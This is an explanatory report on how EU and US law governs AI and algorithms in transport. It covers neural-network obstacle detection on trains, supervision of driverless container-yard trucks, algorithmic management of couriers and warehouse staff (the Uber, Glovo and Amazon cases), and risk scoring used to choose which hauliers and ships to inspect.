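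A cautious company could give the network a limited role. For example, a laser scanner with conventional software could stop a slow train for any large object on the track, while the network only identified objects farther away and slowed the train earlier. The network's mistakes would then cause delays more often than deaths. This wouldn't be enough for a fast train, which must start braking while an object is still far outside the scanner's range.

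### AI for dispatchers

When a train is late or a track is closed, dispatchers change the speed, route or platform of trains, and one local change can disrupt traffic across the network. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of the Swiss and German railways, describe two ways of using AI to reschedule trains.

In the more automated version, the software detects a problem, chooses a response and carries it out. Supervisors review its performance, mostly after the event, and adjust settings such as which trains have priority or how long a delay must be before the software reacts. In the joint version, the dispatcher and the software both propose solutions and check each other's. The dispatcher may have information that the software lacks, for example that a football crowd is about to arrive at a station.

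Having the software check the dispatcher's plan, instead of the dispatcher checking the software's, fits the EDPS's proposal that people record their own judgement first. But it takes longer, which matters after an accident.

Separate signalling logic normally prevents two trains from getting conflicting routes, whether a person or software proposed the plan, so most rescheduling errors cause delays rather than collisions. Some errors can still endanger people, for instance by holding a crowded train in a hot tunnel. A company that introduces rescheduling software should consider these cases when it judges whether the change is significant.

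### Machines that learn

The old Machinery Directive was based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. Its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and has rules for machines that move by themselves and machines whose behaviour can evolve. The AI Omnibus did not postpone that date, although the AI Act's requirements will apply to machinery only through later amendments.

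Manufacturers need an outside assessment of systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" if these perform safety functions. The regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving", which could cover only systems that keep learning in use or also models that were trained in the factory and no longer change. Paul Newman, head of the self-driving software company Oxa, takes the broader view. He told Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, that manufacturers can no longer self-declare machinery that relies on machine learning for safety.

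The broader reading is safer, since a frozen model can fail to detect a person just as a changing one can. This reading would also bring more machines into the AI Act's high-risk category, which depends on third-party assessment. The German testing company TÜV SÜD has assessed Oxa's driverless terminal tractor under the new regulation, and says the tractor is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

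A machine that learns must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on sale, from any planned evolution.

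The regulation requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and that the data remain available for a year. It also requires a log of interventions and new versions of safety software, covering five years after each upload. Both periods are longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. However, the records are "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request. An injured worker who asks a court for the same data may therefore face a dispute over whether the manufacturer can use them for anything else.

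Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. An explanation beforehand is more useful to someone standing next to a truck than one afterwards. Another provision requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify a safety concept that relies on someone watching a screen all night.

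Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards for technical detail until the machinery amendments arrive, according to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. That won't help much in January, because the European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

### People near driverless trucks

The regulation gives manufacturers of autonomous mobile machinery two ways to protect people. They can keep the machine in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or equip it to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. They must do both if the risk assessment requires it.

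ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, sets testable requirements for the second option. The truck must detect a cylinder 600 millimetres long and 200 millimetres in diameter lying across its path, and an upright one about as thick as a lower leg. It doesn't have to distinguish people from other objects. The standard also calls for at least half a metre of clearance beside the truck's route in ordinary operating zones, so that people can get out of the way, and for extra precautions where there is less.

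The standard doesn't cover areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards. Container yards receive lorry drivers from dozens of outside companies, and some of those drivers may never have seen a driverless truck. A terminal that uses the standard should keep them out of the automated lanes or show separately how it protects them.

Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reports that the German company Fernride began moving to driverless terminal tractors near Tallinn after Estonia's transport authority approved its system. TÜV SÜD (2025) had assessed the company's safety and cybersecurity concept under the old directive.

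### An unclear obstacle in a container yard

European Union rules do not require continuous supervision of a driverless truck, but the truck must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. Supervision can involve responding to alerts from the truck. For example, a truck crossing a yard at night might stop for a shape on the ground that could be a tarpaulin or a collapsed worker, and alert a supervisor in the control room.

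| The supervisor | What the regulation requires | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Must see | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position in its area, with alerts about danger | The shape, the ground on both sides of the truck, its planned path and the state of its sensors |
| May command | A stop, a start, or a move to a safe position and state | Hold the truck, restart it when the lane is clear or send it to a marked bay |
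| Must not be able to command | Anything else, or any of these actions without a view of the area and working protective devices | Steer around the shape, switch off the sensors or restart with a frozen camera picture |

If the supervisor decides the shape is tarpaulin and presses "start", the truck should still not drive over it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives orders. Embotech follows the same principle in its yard tractors, which handle all safety-critical functions on board, according to the trade publication EVMagz.

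This rule could prevent errors like the one at the school bus in Austin, where a remote assistant's wrong answer set a stopped car moving, but only if the machine's design complies with it. If a truck displays the question "Is this a person?" and ignores the shape once the supervisor answers "No", the supervisor is part of the detection system. The truck is then no longer performing the safety function by itself, even though a manufacturer might call the supervisor's role assistance.

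Somebody therefore has to remove the tarpaulin, and dock labour agreements may determine who. Before anyone walks into the lane, the supervisor should lock the truck and hold other trucks that use the lane. The lock keeps the truck from restarting when the worker lifts the tarpaulin and the sensors detect a clear path. The regulation allows automatic restarts only if they don't create a hazard.

If someone in the control room steered the truck around the shape instead, the regulation would treat that person as a driver rather than a supervisor. The truck would then need a separate remote-control mode that stops it automatically if the driver loses control, a safety-related part fails or no valid signal arrives within a set time.

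Under one provision, the supervisor may give commands only with a view of the area and working protective devices. This should not be read literally, because that would block even a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor may need it most. The safest design is for the truck to stop by itself as soon as the supervisor loses the picture, and for the stop button to keep working.

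Repeated stops for tarpaulins and puddles will slow the terminal down, and its managers may want to make the sensors less sensitive. They can't do that if it could endanger someone. They would have to ask the manufacturer for a better detector, and the manufacturer would have to show that it still stops for a person on the ground.

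## What are drivers, couriers and warehouse workers owed when software manages them?

Machinery rules stop a terminal manager from weakening a driverless truck's sensors to make it go faster. Software may also set the pace of the people who work near the truck. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. EU law gives its most detailed rights against such software to people who work through an app, while employed drivers and warehouse staff must rely on a mixture of older laws.

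### How a target becomes a hazard

Suppose a warehouse expects 300 items an hour from each picker, or one every 12 seconds. If a six-minute trip to the toilet counts against the target, the picker must take an item every 10.8 seconds for the rest of the hour to catch up. The picker might save time by twisting instead of stepping, even though the software includes no instruction to lift carelessly. A driver with a late delivery can save time by speeding or skipping a break.

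Penalties can also push workers to take risks, even without a target. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. It also describes a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even through illness. Such a system gives riders a reason to work while ill.

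Some of the best evidence on crashes comes from the US, where since December 2017 most long-distance lorries have needed a device that automatically records driving hours. In a 2021 study, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared how the change affected small hauliers, many of which had to install the devices, and large ones, most of which already had them. Breaches of the hours rules fell, but crashes did not measurably fall, and speeding and other unsafe driving increased among small hauliers. A likely reason is that drivers could no longer hide extra hours but still had the same deadlines.

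Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more injuries that were less severe. The robots may have taken over dangerous tasks and left people with faster, more repetitive work. The comparison can't fully separate the robots' effect from that of the higher targets that came with them.

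Other figures show only correlation. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, calculated 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2022, against 3.2 at other warehouses. Amazon's warehouses also differ from the others in their goods, staff turnover and perhaps record-keeping. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in 2024 that an internal Amazon study had linked speed to injuries, but Amazon says a later review found the analysis flawed. In a British survey of more than 200 app-based drivers and riders, published in 2019 by Nicola Christie and Heather Ward, 42% said they had been in a collision that damaged their vehicle. The survey did not include couriers with human dispatchers for comparison.

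This evidence justifies treating pace as a risk that employers must assess, but an inspector can't use it to work out how many injuries a target of 300 items an hour will cause, or whether 250 would be safe.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that organise paid work with the help of automated systems. It gives people who work through them these rights:

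- **Information.** The platform must explain which systems monitor workers or make decisions about them, which data the systems use, and the main parameters and their relative importance. It must do so by the first working day and before relevant changes.
- **Regular evaluation.** At least every two years, people must evaluate how individual decisions by the systems affect workers. They need the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and protection from punishment for doing so.
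- **A human decision.** Only a person may restrict, suspend or terminate an account.
- **An explanation.** A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that a system made or supported, and discuss it with a competent contact person.
- **Written reasons.** For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
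- **Human review.** The worker can request a review and must get a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

The rights to an explanation and review also cover decisions that a system only supported, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee give final approval. But the platform can take up to two weeks to answer a request for review, and a courier with no other income could lose two weeks' earnings while waiting.

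Under Article 12, platforms must assess the risk of accidents and of psychological and physical strain from their automated systems, and take preventive measures. They must not use the systems in any way that "puts undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their health.

This ban is the provision most relevant to crashes, but it covers only platform workers with an employment relationship. Genuinely self-employed couriers have the rights to information, explanation and review but not this protection, although a tight deadline is just as dangerous for them. The directive narrows this gap by presuming an employment relationship where facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive does not define "undue pressure". A delivery time that riders can meet only by speeding should count as undue pressure, but most disputes will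 concern less obvious cases, such as a bonus for accepting ten jobs in a row.

### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026, citing the news site EUobserver). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. A full Czech law is in draft, and its main provisions are expected to apply from January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026).

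A courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until their country has transposed it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who loses money because of the delay in transposing it may be able to sue the state. Neither route will restore a suspended account quickly. Until their countries act, most platform workers depend on data protection law for an explanation.

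### Employed drivers and warehouse staff

A parcel company that employs its drivers and gives them routes through an app is not normally a digital labour platform, because it delivers parcels for customers rather than matching customers with workers. Its staff may have different rights from platform workers even when the software managing them is very similar.

| Protection | Employed through a platform | Self-employed on a platform | Employed by an ordinary haulier or warehouse |
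|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the system | Platform Work Directive | Platform Work Directive | GDPR; notice of high-risk AI from December 2027 |
| A person must decide on suspension | Yes | Yes | Only where GDPR Article 22 applies |
| Reasons | In writing by the day a serious decision takes effect | The same | On request under the GDPR or AI Act, if their conditions are met; national dismissal law may add more |
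| Protection from an unsafe pace | Ban on undue pressure, and safety-at-work law | Mostly national law | Safety-at-work law |

The AI Act's high-risk duties for work-management software don't apply yet. If the EU loosens Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Digital Omnibus proposes, the gap in protection between platform workers and other workers will widen, because the Platform Work Directive would still protect platform workers by requiring a human decision.

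Employed staff have stronger protection against the pace of work. Since the early 1990s, the EU's framework directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, has required employers to assess all risks and adapt work to the individual, particularly to reduce the effects of "work at a predetermined work-rate". These duties apply whether an algorithm or a conveyor belt sets the pace, regardless of whether the system uses AI or personal data or whether a manager approved the target.

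Regulation (EC) 561/2006 sets more specific rules for drivers of heavy lorries. It forbids hauliers to link pay to distance, speed of delivery or the amount of goods carried if this endangers road safety or encourages breaches of the driving-time rules. Hauliers must also organise work so that drivers can comply with those rules. An inspector could check a month of software-generated schedules against the required breaks without knowing how the software produced them. But authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing these duties, which don't require hauliers to explain a particular route to a driver.

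### Uber and Ola: when human review is symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, which had their European bases in the Netherlands. Some of the drivers had lost access to Uber's app after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because employees in a specialist risk team had examined the signals before it deactivated the accounts. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

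However, the appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees involved had, or that they had spoken to the drivers before deciding. Its standard messages to drivers showed no sign of individual assessment. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore applied, and Uber had to explain the decisions. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not properly explained two of the decisions.

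The other two rulings concerned how the companies managed drivers who were still working. Uber had to provide information about its automated decisions on ride allocation and fares. Ola had to explain its "fraud probability score", the earnings profile it used in allocating work, and its automated deductions from drivers' pay. The court rejected the companies' claim that trade secrets justified withholding this information. Drivers need to know the main factors in these decisions and their weight, but not the source code.

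The judgment on deactivation rightly places the burden on the company, because only the company knows who reviewed a case, what that person saw and how often reviewers disagree with the software. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position in draft guidance in 2025, which required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

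In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case about deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It found that software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that these decisions had no human review at all, whereas the earlier case concerned the quality of review. CNIL had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

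Uber is appealing the fine. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says it ended the policies years ago.

### Foodinho: two fines for similar failures

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery app Glovo, managed about 19,000 riders with a score based partly on customer ratings and completed orders. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so a rider who turned down deliveries in heavy rain could find fewer good shifts left the following week.

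The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly told riders how the system worked or ensured that its results were accurate and fair. Riders also had no adequate way to contest a decision or get a human to intervene. The authority ordered the company to give riders a way to do so, check its algorithms for errors and discrimination, and prevent misuse of customer ratings.

In October 2022, a 26-year-old Glovo rider died after a collision during a delivery in Florence. The app then sent an automated message that it had deactivated his account for breaking the terms and conditions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a new investigation and in November 2024 fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, €5 million. The authority found that Foodinho, which by then had more than 35,000 riders, still used automated scoring and account blocking without the safeguards the law requires.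 It also found that the company shared riders' locations with other companies, sometimes when they weren't working, and used facial recognition unlawfully. The Garante banned the facial recognition and ordered Foodinho to have trained people check decisions to block accounts.

The fine doesn't establish that the score contributed to the rider's death, because a privacy authority can't rule on that question. The second case does show that the first fine and order had achieved little in three years. An authority that orders human review should check a sample of reviewed cases within months, as the Amsterdam court in effect did when it penalised Uber.

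### Amazon France: lawful indicators, unlawful storage

Amazon's French warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they handle. In December 2023, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, partly over three indicators based on this data. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes them. The "Stow Machine Gun" registered an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" recorded breaks in scanning of ten minutes or more, and "latency" recorded breaks of one to ten minutes.

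CNIL wrote of "continuous pressure" and considered this monitoring excessive because workers might have to justify even a very short pause. It also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough for appraisals and training. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon replied that the scanning indicator helped ensure workers checked items for damage and used safe postures. After the fine, the company said it would switch off that indicator and raise the idle limit to 30 minutes.

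On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found all three indicators lawful and cut the fine to €15 million. It held that they did not excessively infringe workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* explains that the scanning indicator flagged possible mistakes and did not set a speed, while the latency indicator covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks. But Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, and it had not contested other breaches, such as informing temporary staff poorly.

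The court was right to distinguish the indicators, because a warning against scanning too fast could protect workers, while a warning about idleness could discourage someone with a sore back from resting. But neither CNIL nor the court had to decide how many items a worker could safely handle in an hour, and CNIL accepted that Amazon's high performance targets could justify the scanner system. Someone who scans an item every ten seconds all day triggers none of the three indicators but may still be working fast enough to get injured.

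### American quota laws: disclose the target

Some US states regulate that pace more directly. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty for missing it. An employer may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. Workers who believe a quota does this can request their own speed data for the previous 90 days, and the employer must supply it within 21 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws.

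Disclosing quotas avoids most of the difficulties with explaining an algorithm. A picker or an inspector can check a target of 300 items an hour with a watch, whether a neural network or a shift manager chose it. But disclosure alone would not make an impossible target safer. The restrictions on quotas protect workers from such targets, though they cover only people inside the warehouse and not delivery drivers.

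Targets that depend on other workers' speed are harder to disclose than fixed quotas. In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and compared workers with their colleagues. But if managers warn the slowest tenth of a shift, each worker still has a target, which rises when the others speed up. A useful notice would give the comparison group, the cut-off and the speed that would have met it in recent weeks.

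### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Employers object that detailed explanations could help competitors copy their systems. That is a reasonable argument for withholding source code or the exact design of a pricing model, but workers rarely need either. Telling a worker the target, the main factors in a score or the evidence for a suspension reveals much less. If an explanation would still expose a trade secret, a court or authority can examine the information, as the Court of Justice required in the Austrian credit case.

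The risk that workers will game the rules is a stronger argument against disclosure when the software looks for fraud. Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to take needless detours or accept trips that they did not intend to complete. If the company published the exact thresholds, dishonest drivers could stay just below them. It can still show an accused driver the trip in question, since an honest driver may have a good explanation, such as a closed road. The argument mostly doesn't apply to safety limits, because an employer should want drivers to respond to a disclosed limit on speeding by driving more slowly.

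Human review also costs money, and a small platform may struggle to keep trained staff available at night. Rapid suspension can protect passengers too, for example after a report of an assault. But reviewing the most serious decisions may not be expensive. Uber says in its defence that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If each review took two hours, reviewing them all would take 252 hours, or just over six weeks of one person's working time. Fraud suspensions are probably far more common, so the cost of reviewing them depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms.

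## What happens when an authority uses an algorithm to choose whom to inspect?

Transport authorities score the companies they supervise because inspectors can check only a small share of the lorries, buses and ships in service, and stopping them at random would mostly delay safe operators. Under this risk-based inspection, authorities calculate each operator's score from records of its past inspections and crashes. A worse score makes an inspection more likely, and the results of that inspection feed into the next score.

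### How the loop can confirm an error

Suppose two hauliers, North and South, each have defects on 10% of their lorries. An authority carries out 100 inspections a year. It begins with 80 at North and 20 at South because of an old, mistaken suspicion about North. After that, it divides each year's inspections in proportion to the defects it found at each haulier the year before.

| | North | South |
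|---|---|---|
| Inspections in year 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Defects found | 8 | 2 |
| Inspections in year 2 | 80 | 20 |

Every year the results seem to justify the suspicion, although the two fleets are equally safe. The authority can remove this error by dividing the number of defects found by the number of inspections, which gives both fleets a defect rate of 10%.

A rate doesn't help with operators that inspectors have stopped visiting. If a third haulier has defects on 30% of its lorries, there is about a 34% chance (0.7³) that three inspections in a row will find nothing. If the authority then stops inspecting this haulier, it may not discover its mistake until there is a crash.

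One remedy is to choose some operators at random. If targeted inspections find defects 30% of the time and random ones 10%, switching 100 inspections from targeted to random means finding about 20 fewer defects, but the authority learns about defects at operators it would not have selected using its score.

### How the US Safety Measurement System ranks companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US regulator of lorry and bus companies, has used its Safety Measurement System (SMS) since 2010. The system helps it decide which companies should get warning letters, roadside inspections or investigations. According to FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026), it sorts two years of data into seven categories: unsafe driving, crashes, working hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness. For the last five,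 the calculation is:

measure = sum of (severity × time weight) for all violations ÷ sum of time weights for all inspections

Severity runs from 1 to 10, with extra points for some violations that take a driver or vehicle off the road. The time weight is 3 for the past six months, 2 for the six months before that and 1 for the second year.

Suppose inspectors have checked a company's drivers five times: twice in the past six months, once nine months ago and twice in the year before that. The inspection weights add up to 10. If inspectors found working-hours violations of severity 5 last month, 7 nine months ago and 1 earlier, the measure is (15 + 14 + 1) ÷ 10 = 3. A clean inspection tomorrow would lower it to about 2.3.

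FMCSA then ranks the company against others with a similar number of inspections, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst. For working hours, unsafe driving and crashes, an ordinary freight company gets an alert at 65, a haulier of hazardous materials at 60 and a bus company at 50. The thresholds are mostly higher in the other categories, which have a weaker link to crashes.

Dividing violations by the number of inspections avoids the error in the North and South example. But FMCSA divides unsafe-driving violations by fleet size and mileage, because speeding is often the reason police stop a lorry. A company can therefore score worse because it drives where police stop more lorries. The crash category is a partial check on the loop, since police report crashes whether or not anyone has inspected the company.

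States also differ in how often they inspect and what they look for. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, complained that scores often reflect "where a motor carrier operates, not how safely it does so". FMCSA replied in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) that correcting for these differences would not identify dangerous companies any better and would undermine its programme of safety grants to states. The first point is a good reason not to change the system, but the second does not answer the complaint of a company whose lorries are as safe as those of a rival in a more lenient state.

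FMCSA audits new companies and uses a separate tool to encourage roadside inspectors to stop vehicles from other companies with little or no inspection history.

The scores pick out riskier companies on average. An analysis cited in FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) found that companies with at least one alert had a crash rate 61% higher than those without. However, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a study that Congress ordered from the US National Academies, noted that FMCSA had never directly checked whether the individual companies it flagged were operating unsafely. Small companies are the hardest to judge. On the study's figures, an average lorry driven 150,000 miles a year would go 470 years between fatal crashes and 23 years between injury crashes, so two years without a crash reveal very little about a company with one lorry.

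### Why FMCSA rejected a more sophisticated model

The National Academies panel considered the SMS reasonable overall but advised FMCSA to develop and test a model based on item response theory. Exam designers use this method to estimate a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers, taking into account how hard each question is. In the inspection model, the violations replace the questions, and the hidden quantity is the company's safety culture. A common version is:

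P(violation *i* at company *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)))

Here *θ* is how unsafe the company is, *b* is the level of *θ* at which the violation has a 50% chance of occurring, and *a* is how sharply the violation separates safe companies from unsafe ones. The model estimates all three from inspection records, so experts don't have to set severity points. For example, worn tyres might turn out to reveal a lot about a company's safety and a missing form very little.

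FMCSA built the model and decided against using it in 2023. It found that the model picked out too many small companies with few inspections and little time on the road, and that it did not account for mileage or fleet size when judging unsafe driving. A run took four weeks, compared with two days for the SMS. FMCSA also objected that most people in the industry could not understand the model, and that a company could not calculate its own result or see which violations had worsened that result.

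This last objection also partly applies to the SMS. As the National Academies panel noted, a company can't work out its percentile without data on every other company in its group. But it can calculate its own measure, and the company in the example above can see that last month's violation accounts for half of it.

FMCSA may not have lost much accuracy by choosing a simpler system. When it gave the new model the same company groups and minimum data requirements as the SMS, the two produced similar results. But the agency ran this test itself, and a different design might have taken mileage into account. Dan Horvath of the American Trucking Associations thought the model had shown promise but agreed that a regulator should be able to explain its method simply, according to Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA’s Rejection of IRT*.

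The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, suggested running the new model in parallel with the SMS, which would have been worth trying. FMCSA could have sent inspectors to companies that only the new model flagged. The inspectors could have identified a worn brake even if the company didn't understand why it had been chosen for inspection.

### The revised method

The failed experiment led FMCSA to improve the SMS, and it confirmed the changes in November 2024. The revised method merges 973 violation codes into 116 groups and replaces the ten-point severity scale with weights of 1 or 2. Several industry groups feared that this would blur the difference between minor and serious violations. FMCSA answered that the number of violations mattered more than the exact weight of each. It calculated that the companies selected by the revised method would have 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, 10%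 more than those selected by the current method. The national average is 5. In this case, making the system easier to understand also seems to have made it slightly more accurate.

The revision also fixes a flaw that can make a company's percentile worse after a clean inspection. In an example from FMCSA, a company with ten inspections is at the 53rd percentile. A clean eleventh inspection moves it into a group with better records, and its percentile rises to 75. Under the revised method, the same company goes from 67.4 to 67, but it would be above a threshold of 65 both before and after the inspection. Once FMCSA has set the benchmarks, a company's percentile will change only with its own record, which partly answers the National Academies' complaint.

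FMCSA left the launch date to a later notice, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA to move ahead with revamped CSA scores*. Companies have been able to preview their results since 2023, but the official method FMCSA published in June 2026 still used the old groups and weights.

### Scores that operators can work out themselves

European port inspectors use a simpler score for ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among maritime authorities in Europe and Canada. Since 2011, the main factors have been:

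| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Passenger ship, tanker or bulk carrier | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag state with a poor inspection record | 1 or 2 |
| Poor record of the organisation that certifies the ship for its flag state | 1 |
| Poor record of the company that operates the ship | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in three years | 1 |

A ship with five points or more is high-risk. A 15-year-old bulk carrier with no other points scores three, and inspectors would normally check it every 10 to 12 months. If a company with a poor record takes it over, it scores five and is due for inspection every five to six months. Low-risk ships are due after 24 to 36 months, so no ship that visits regularly should go uninspected indefinitely, which limits the feedback loop. However, a sound ship can score badly because of faults inspectors found on the same company's other ships.

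Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) scores lorry and bus operators on three years of vehicle tests, roadside checks and prosecutions. It divides points for defects and offences by the number of checks and sorts operators into green, amber and red bands. Operators without data go into a grey band, so the agency doesn't mistake a lack of inspections for a good record. The bands have fixed limits, so an operator can't move into the red just because its rivals have improved. But a simple ratio treats two bad checks out of four the same as 200 out of 400, although the second result is far more reliable. The US Safety Measurement System (SMS) handles this better by comparing companies with similar amounts of data.

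Public algorithm registers should make such tools easier to find. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, and British public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools in a standard format. An entry typically explains what a tool is for, which data it uses and what part people play in the decision. This helps journalists and trade associations ask informed questions. But an operator needs the weights and thresholds to check its own score, so the DVSA's guidance on how it calculates the score may be more useful to operators than a register entry.

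### What can an operator demand?

European authorities must generally give reasons for formal decisions, such as a fine or an order detaining a ship, and operators can appeal. Choosing whom to inspect is usually not a formal decision. When an authority fines an operator, its reasons concern what the inspector found and need not mention the algorithm's score that led to the inspection. This is acceptable for a single roadside check, which may delay a compliant operator by half an hour, but it is harder to justify when a faulty score leads to an operator being stopped every week.

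Operators have stronger rights to correct the underlying data. In the US, companies and drivers can challenge inspection and crash records through an online system called DataQs. If a court dismisses the charge behind a violation, FMCSA removes the violation from the score once it has proof of the dismissal. It also excludes certain types of crashes if the company shows it could not have prevented them.

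FMCSA tightened DataQs, its process for challenging inspection records, in April 2026. Overdrive's *DataQs reform* (2026) reports that officers may no longer decide challenges to their own inspections. A refusal must name the person who made it, identify the evidence and give a full explanation, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauling DataQ system*. The changes were in place nationwide by October, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026). Companies still can't use the process to argue that the algorithm's weights are wrong or that their home state inspects too often.

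EU data protection law protects individuals, so it adds little for large companies. A self-employed driver can use it because a one-person business's score is information about that person. After the *SCHUFA* judgment, a score that inspectors follow almost automatically could itself count as an automated decision. A single roadside stop probably affects the driver too little to qualify, but an automatic suspension of the driver's licence would be serious enough. When an authority investigates crimes, a separate EU directive applies and allows more secrecy.

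The AI Act covers few of these tools. A fixed points table written by people, such as the ship risk profile, is not an AI system under the Act. A model that learns from data may be one, but Annex III does not list the selection of transport companies for inspection. Its entry on law enforcement covers some profiling of individuals in criminal cases, which a lorry inspectorate does not normally do. An authority could therefore use a neural network to choose which hauliers to inspect without having to meet the Act's high-risk duties.

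### Does publishing the formula help operators cheat?

Authorities often keep their scoring models secret so that nobody can game them. The Dutch government made this argument for SyRI, a system that searched for welfare fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the risk model worked.

As with safety limits for drivers, disclosing how a score is calculated does little harm when an operator can improve the score only by becoming safer, for example by repairing its brakes. The National Academies panel thought the SMS would work better if companies could calculate how each inspection affects their scores, because they would know what to improve.

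Self-reported data are easier to exploit. FMCSA's measure of unsafe driving divides a company's violations by its fleet size, multiplied by a factor that depends on mileage. For companies running mainly articulated lorries or coaches, the factor rises from 1 at 80,000 miles per vehicle a year to 1.6 at 160,000. Such a company could therefore cut its measure by 37.5% by falsely reporting 160,000 miles per vehicle instead of 80,000. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, warned FMCSA that companies might overstate their mileage. Checking the reports against odometer readings would be a better defence than secrecy, because any haulier can guess that the same number of violations looks better over more miles.

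Some operators escape a bad record by closing one company and opening another, which they can do without knowing the formula for the risk score. Ships are harder to disguise because each keeps the same identification number for life, but an owner can still take a point or two off a ship's risk score by registering it under a flag with a better record.

FMCSA has published its formula since 2010, and the companies it flags still crash more often than others. Publication therefore hasn't made the score useless, though a secret formula might have worked better. Since 2015, Congress has barred the public from seeing the percentiles of freight companies, while those of bus companies remain public. Publishing percentiles puts commercial pressure on unsafe hauliers, but an error can drive away a small company's customers, and the National Academies panel could not say whether the benefits outweighed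 the harm.

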